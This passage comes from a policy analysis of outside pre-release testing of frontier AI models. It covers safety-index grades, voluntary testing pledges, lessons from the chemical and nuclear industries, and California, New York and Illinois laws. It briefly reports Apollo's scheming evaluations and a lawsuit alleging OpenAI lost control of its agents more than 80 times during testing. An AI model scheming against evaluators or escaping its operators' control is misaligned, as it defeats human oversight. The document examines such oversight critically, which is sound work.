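The number of organisations listed for a company is a poor guide to how much independent testing took place. Meta has the most, with eight, but four of them mainly helped to model threats, design tests and interpret results, which the Frontier Model Forum would call supplementation. A fifth, Scale AI, is hard to regard as independent because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI work.

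Anthropic has only one outside tester in the table, and a reviewer for the Institute criticised its "minimal external footprint". Outsiders were more involved in reviewing Anthropic's written evidence, including METR, which reviewed the company's risk reports. The UK institute had good access to Opus 4.7, including the model's full reasoning in the misalignment tests. One well-equipped tester may find more than several who have only a few days each, but there is no record of anyone outside government testing the model's biological capabilities before it went on sale.

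Apollo Research tested three of the five models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. This makes good use of rare expertise and lets Apollo compare rival models in a way that no developer can. But Apollo was the only named outside specialist in scheming, so if its methods missed some form of scheming, no other named specialist was there to catch it in any of the three models.

OpenAI disclosed the most about its testers' independence. It offers to pay all of them regardless of what they find, and some decline. It says that CAISI, the UK institute and METR have no financial ties to it and no significant commercial dependence on it, but says neither about Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. METR gave OpenAI general information about AI research and loss of control but did not test GPT-5.5. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests, but they may publish results of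 tests they later run on the public model.

The public learned little about what the testers found. The most informative result came from Apollo, which found no evidence that the version of GPT-5.5 it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models did. How reassuring this is depends on how safe the earlier models were.

The longest tests lasted three weeks, which is at most 15 business days, less than the 20 in AEF-1 and the EU Code. OpenAI's longest test was in the same range as for GPT-5 in 2025, and Google's was shorter than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

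### Testing before release and testing before internal use

Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished after the company's staff had already been using the model widely. That timing is early enough to catch misuse by customers, but too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack did.

Meta reported that outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google did not state whether external testing came before or after internal use. In its findings, the Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal use, but its evidence sheet also records Meta's disclosure.

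### Reading the gaps

"Not stated" in the table means only that the Institute's researchers found no statement. xAI may have used outside testers for Grok 4.1. In 2025 it reported giving an evaluator more than five weeks with a model, and METR says that xAI, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has given it access and free use of models. METR doesn't specify which xAI models it received or whether it had them before release, so its statement doesn't show whether xAI used outside testers for Grok 4.1.

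Z.ai gave the clearest answer of the weaker performers, telling the Institute that it had not commissioned any external testing before release. Mistral has not publicly mentioned such testing and did not answer the survey. Both companies affirmed external red teaming when they signed at Seoul. Z.ai's answer is better evidence of a broken promise than Mistral's silence, which gives companies that expect criticism a reason not to answer.

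Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can still write that none were, but leaving the subject out could break the law. Grok 4.1's model card came out about six weeks before the requirement took effect.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

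The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The Institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and OpenAI's was 2.28.

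Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outsiders. The table gives the evidence on each and the overall grade for risk assessment.

| Company | Independent review of the company's evaluations | Outside testing before release | Bounty for flaws in model behaviour | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Yes | Yes, for biology jailbreaks | C+ |
| OpenAI | None found | Yes | Yes, for biology jailbreaks | C+ |
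| Google DeepMind | None found | Yes | Partly; some AI abuse issues qualify | C+ |
| Meta | None found | Yes | No; privacy and security flaws only | D+ |
| xAI | None found | Not stated | No; model behaviour and AI safety excluded | D- |
| Z.ai | None found | Company says none | None found | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None found | No public mention | None found | F |

The first column is blank for all nine companies. It records whether a developer commissioned independent experts to verify its own dangerous-capability tests of the model and judge its interpretation of the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are close to this, but Anthropic's entry is for Opus 4.7. A company can thus arrange a serious outside review and still get no credit for it in the row for its latest model.

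From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks, so the report might not show whether a particular test of a model was any good.

The bounty column helps clarify whether Meta's and xAI's bounty schemes cover jailbreaks, which was hard to establish from other sources. xAI's programme explicitly excludes model behaviour. Meta's covers problems such as extracting private training data. In its summary, the Institute also credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the evidence sheet doesn't support this.

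Readers can learn little about external testing from the grades. If every indicator had equal weight, the three about outsiders would make up a twelfth of a company's overall score, and testing before release would make up one thirty-sixth. The Institute's grading scale describes a D as "no external review", yet Meta got a D+ even though its sheet listed eight outside organisations. The reviewers may have marked it down for other weaknesses, such as the lack of manipulation tests, or may have doubted that those organisations were independent. Outsiders can't check either explanation because individual grades are confidential.

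Mistral came last in the index and disputed its method. It told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is somewhat reasonable for indicators such as system prompts, which anyone running a downloaded model can change. It is much weaker for testing before release, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey.

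The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also has its own position on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. That indicator doesn't affect the evidence sheets on testing, which mostly record what the companies disclosed and are more useful than the grades.

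On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest. The index therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's Astra.

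## Whether voluntary testing pledges change what companies do

A pledge makes a difference only if a company tests more, or gives testers better access, than it would have without the pledge. Nobody can directly observe what the company would have done otherwise. There is fairly good evidence that pledges have led companies to publish safety documents, and much weaker evidence that they have led to more outside testing. In other industries, voluntary codes have worked better when backed by inspections and a regulator. Three US states have now given some AI companies' promises legal force, but none of their laws requires outside testing of models.

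### The argument that pledges work

The case for pledges rests on four premises: companies value their reputations, outsiders can see when a company breaks a promise, a breach costs more than the testing, and good practice spreads among competitors. On the first three, a company with no other reason to test will keep its promise if:

chance that outsiders detect a breach × loss if they do > cost of testing

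Suppose an outside test costs $500,000, which is within the range *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for its lowest level of audit, and a company would lose $20 million if it were caught breaking a pledge to test. Testing makes financial sense if the chance of being caught is above 2.5%. If testing also delays a launch at a cost of $10 million, the chance has to be above 52.5%. The $20 million and $10 million figures are invented, but they show why a company might keep its pledge when a test is quick but break it when the test would delay a launch.

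Companies do respond to criticism. After complaints that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models, it gave the outside evaluators of GPT-5.5 the final launch candidates as well. But a developer's customers may not care about outside testing as much as its critics do. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, although it had affirmed external red teaming at Seoul. Z.ai probably didn't expect this admission to do serious damage, since it could have left the question blank.

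Companies copy their competitors' promises faster than their practices. Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators the same day, but the access OpenAI announced two months later was much narrower than he had promised. Competition can also weaken promises, as it weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### Whether outsiders can see a breach

Of the four premises, visibility is the weakest. It varies a great deal with what the company promised.

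Anyone can easily check whether a Seoul signatory has published a safety framework, and two groups keep public lists.

It is harder to establish whether outside testing took place, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried to score it from public documents.

The terms of a test are even harder to check, because often only the company and the tester know them, and the tester may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. SecureBio's disclosure about its shortened test of Astra is a rare exception, possible because OpenAI had agreed to a specific number of days and SecureBio was free to publish it.

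Outsiders are least likely to see what a company did with the findings. If a manager reads a warning and ignores it, usually only employees know. California's SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the state attorney general. The protection covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An engineer in another department who learned that the company had cancelled an outside test might not qualify.

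Even a state with legal powers can struggle to find out what happened inside a company. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a demand for information about incidents involving the company's models. In a lawsuit that November, the office alleged that OpenAI had supplied only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is accurate, a journalist working from a system card has little chance of discovering that a company ignored a warning.

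A company that cares only about its reputation has good reason to publish the promised document, but much less reason to give testers enough time or act on their findings.

### The argument that pledges change little

Critics argue that companies promise what they already do, revise any promise that becomes costly, and use pledges to put off regulation.

The claim about existing practice fits the leading developers well. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before it signed the White House commitments, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The claim fits the other signatories less well, because nine of them published their first framework after the summit, several in the ten days before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain unless the deadline mattered, and it is the best available evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. But publishing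 a framework doesn't show that a company arranged any tests, and the eight signatories without one seem to have faced few consequences.

There is plenty of evidence that companies revise their promises. xAI and OpenAI both weakened what their frameworks promised about outside testers. These changes show that a promise may not last, but it may still have had an effect while it was in force, since a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't constrain it. Revisions can also add commitments, as when Anthropic introduced external reviews in the same rewrite that removed its pause pledge.

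The claim that voluntary pledges discourage regulation is the hardest to test. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing, and a legislator who was misled might see less need for a law. But California, New York and Illinois all passed laws. The California and New York laws both include a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They then make such frameworks compulsory because not all developers were disclosing enough. Legislators in these states seem to have copied voluntary practice.

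It may also have limited what they asked for. Both laws require a company to follow a framework it writes itself, instead of a public standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for mandatory outside audits, but the requirement was dropped from both laws. There is no evidence in the record that the pledges were the reason. Companies also disagreed about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while industry groups opposed it.

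### What companies would have done anyway

Neither side can say what the companies would have done without the pledges. One approach is to compare signatories with non-signatories. Seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index had signed at Seoul, and the index has records of outside testing before release for four of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It has no such records for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the two that had not signed.

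Of the nine companies, the four that used outside testers had all signed the pledge, but this is very weak evidence that signing made a difference. Seven of the nine had signed, so if four had used outside testers for reasons unrelated to the pledge, all four would be signatories about 28% of the time by chance. The four are also large American companies or parts of them, while both non-signatories are Chinese, so size or country could explain the difference. The same problem applies to the higher scores of Frontier Model Forum members on the White House commitments.

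Comparing the same companies before and after a pledge doesn't show whether the pledge increased outside testing. Testing would probably have grown anyway, because models became more dangerous after 2023 and more organisations learned to test them.

The change of government in 2025 is another imperfect test of the pledges. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the companies' commitments. The leading developers continued to use outside testers, perhaps because of their promises, or perhaps because the tests were useful to them and the government's own institute still wanted access.

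Companies could supply better evidence of a pledge's effect by recording their testing plans before they sign and later reporting what changed. Without such a record, a company can credit the pledge for a test it had already planned.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary codes in the chemical industry for much longer. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to accept. In its early years, the programme had no outside verification and no real penalties.

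*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that chemical companies in a self-regulation programme improved their pollution records more slowly than those outside it. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried more carefully to account for the kinds of companies that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

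These findings count against the idea that a trade body's code will change behaviour by itself. They don't show that AI pledges make testing worse, because chemical companies may have joined for reasons that don't apply to AI developers. US law also required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare members with non-members on the same measure. AI developers do not have to publish comparable figures on how long outsiders test their models or what access they get.

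The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows the results to the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with substantially improving safety. The companies knew that another accident at any plant could damage them all, and executives did not want their peers to see a poor rating.

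Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at one could hurt the others. But the nuclear industry's institute could send inspectors into any member's plant, and a federal regulator backed it. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance but does not inspect its members.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. The facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, but less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. This suggests that close monitoring after a company signs a pledge may do more to make the company keep it than threats beforehand.

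### How a promise can gain legal force

A voluntary promise that misleads people can have legal consequences under the federal law on deceptive practices or state consumer-protection laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a law that prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

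The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its internal policies. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

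No court has ruled on these allegations, and they concern OpenAI's safeguards during its own testing, not a promise to use outside testers. But a similar claim could apply to such a promise. If a company said that independent experts had tested its new model for ten days when they had not, the statement would be false. A prosecutor would find it much harder to disprove a statement that the company used outside experts "as appropriate".

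A statute can also legally bind companies to their own policies. The three state laws apply their main duties to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties involving outsiders | Is outside testing required? | Maximum penalty |
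|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that describes the use of third parties; disclose how far evaluators were involved with each new model | No, only disclosure | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | No, only disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
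| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same as California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | No, but an outside audit is | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

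Under all three laws, the wording of a company's framework determines what the state can enforce. If a company promises in its framework that an independent evaluator will test every flagship model for ten working days, and then skips the test, it has failed to follow its framework and could face a penalty. If it wrote only that it "may" use evaluators, skipping the test does not violate the framework, although the company must still disclose how far evaluators were involved.

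A company can also remove the promise. If the change is material, each law gives the company 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. A developer could therefore drop the ten-day test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. The report it publishes with the model would still have to disclose how much evaluators were involved.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the state's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would be at least as much as the cost of the test but only a tenth of the cost of the delay. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might matter more than the fine.

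Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, California risks enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its argument follows from how little outsiders can see. The paper also quotes an expert report to California's governor, which cites the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence.

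Legal liability could also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. This is a real concern for interviews and blog posts, but less so for frameworks and model reports, because the law requires companies to publish them.

Of the three states, Illinois does the most to reveal when a company breaks its promises. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one to require independent audits. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the company can require the auditor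 to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

If a company had promised a ten-day outside test and allowed only five days, the auditor would have to describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor would not have to test the model or judge whether ten days was enough.

The audit duty starts in 2028, so developers have more than a year to remove any promise they don't want an auditor to check. Developers covered by California's law would have to publicly justify each material change.
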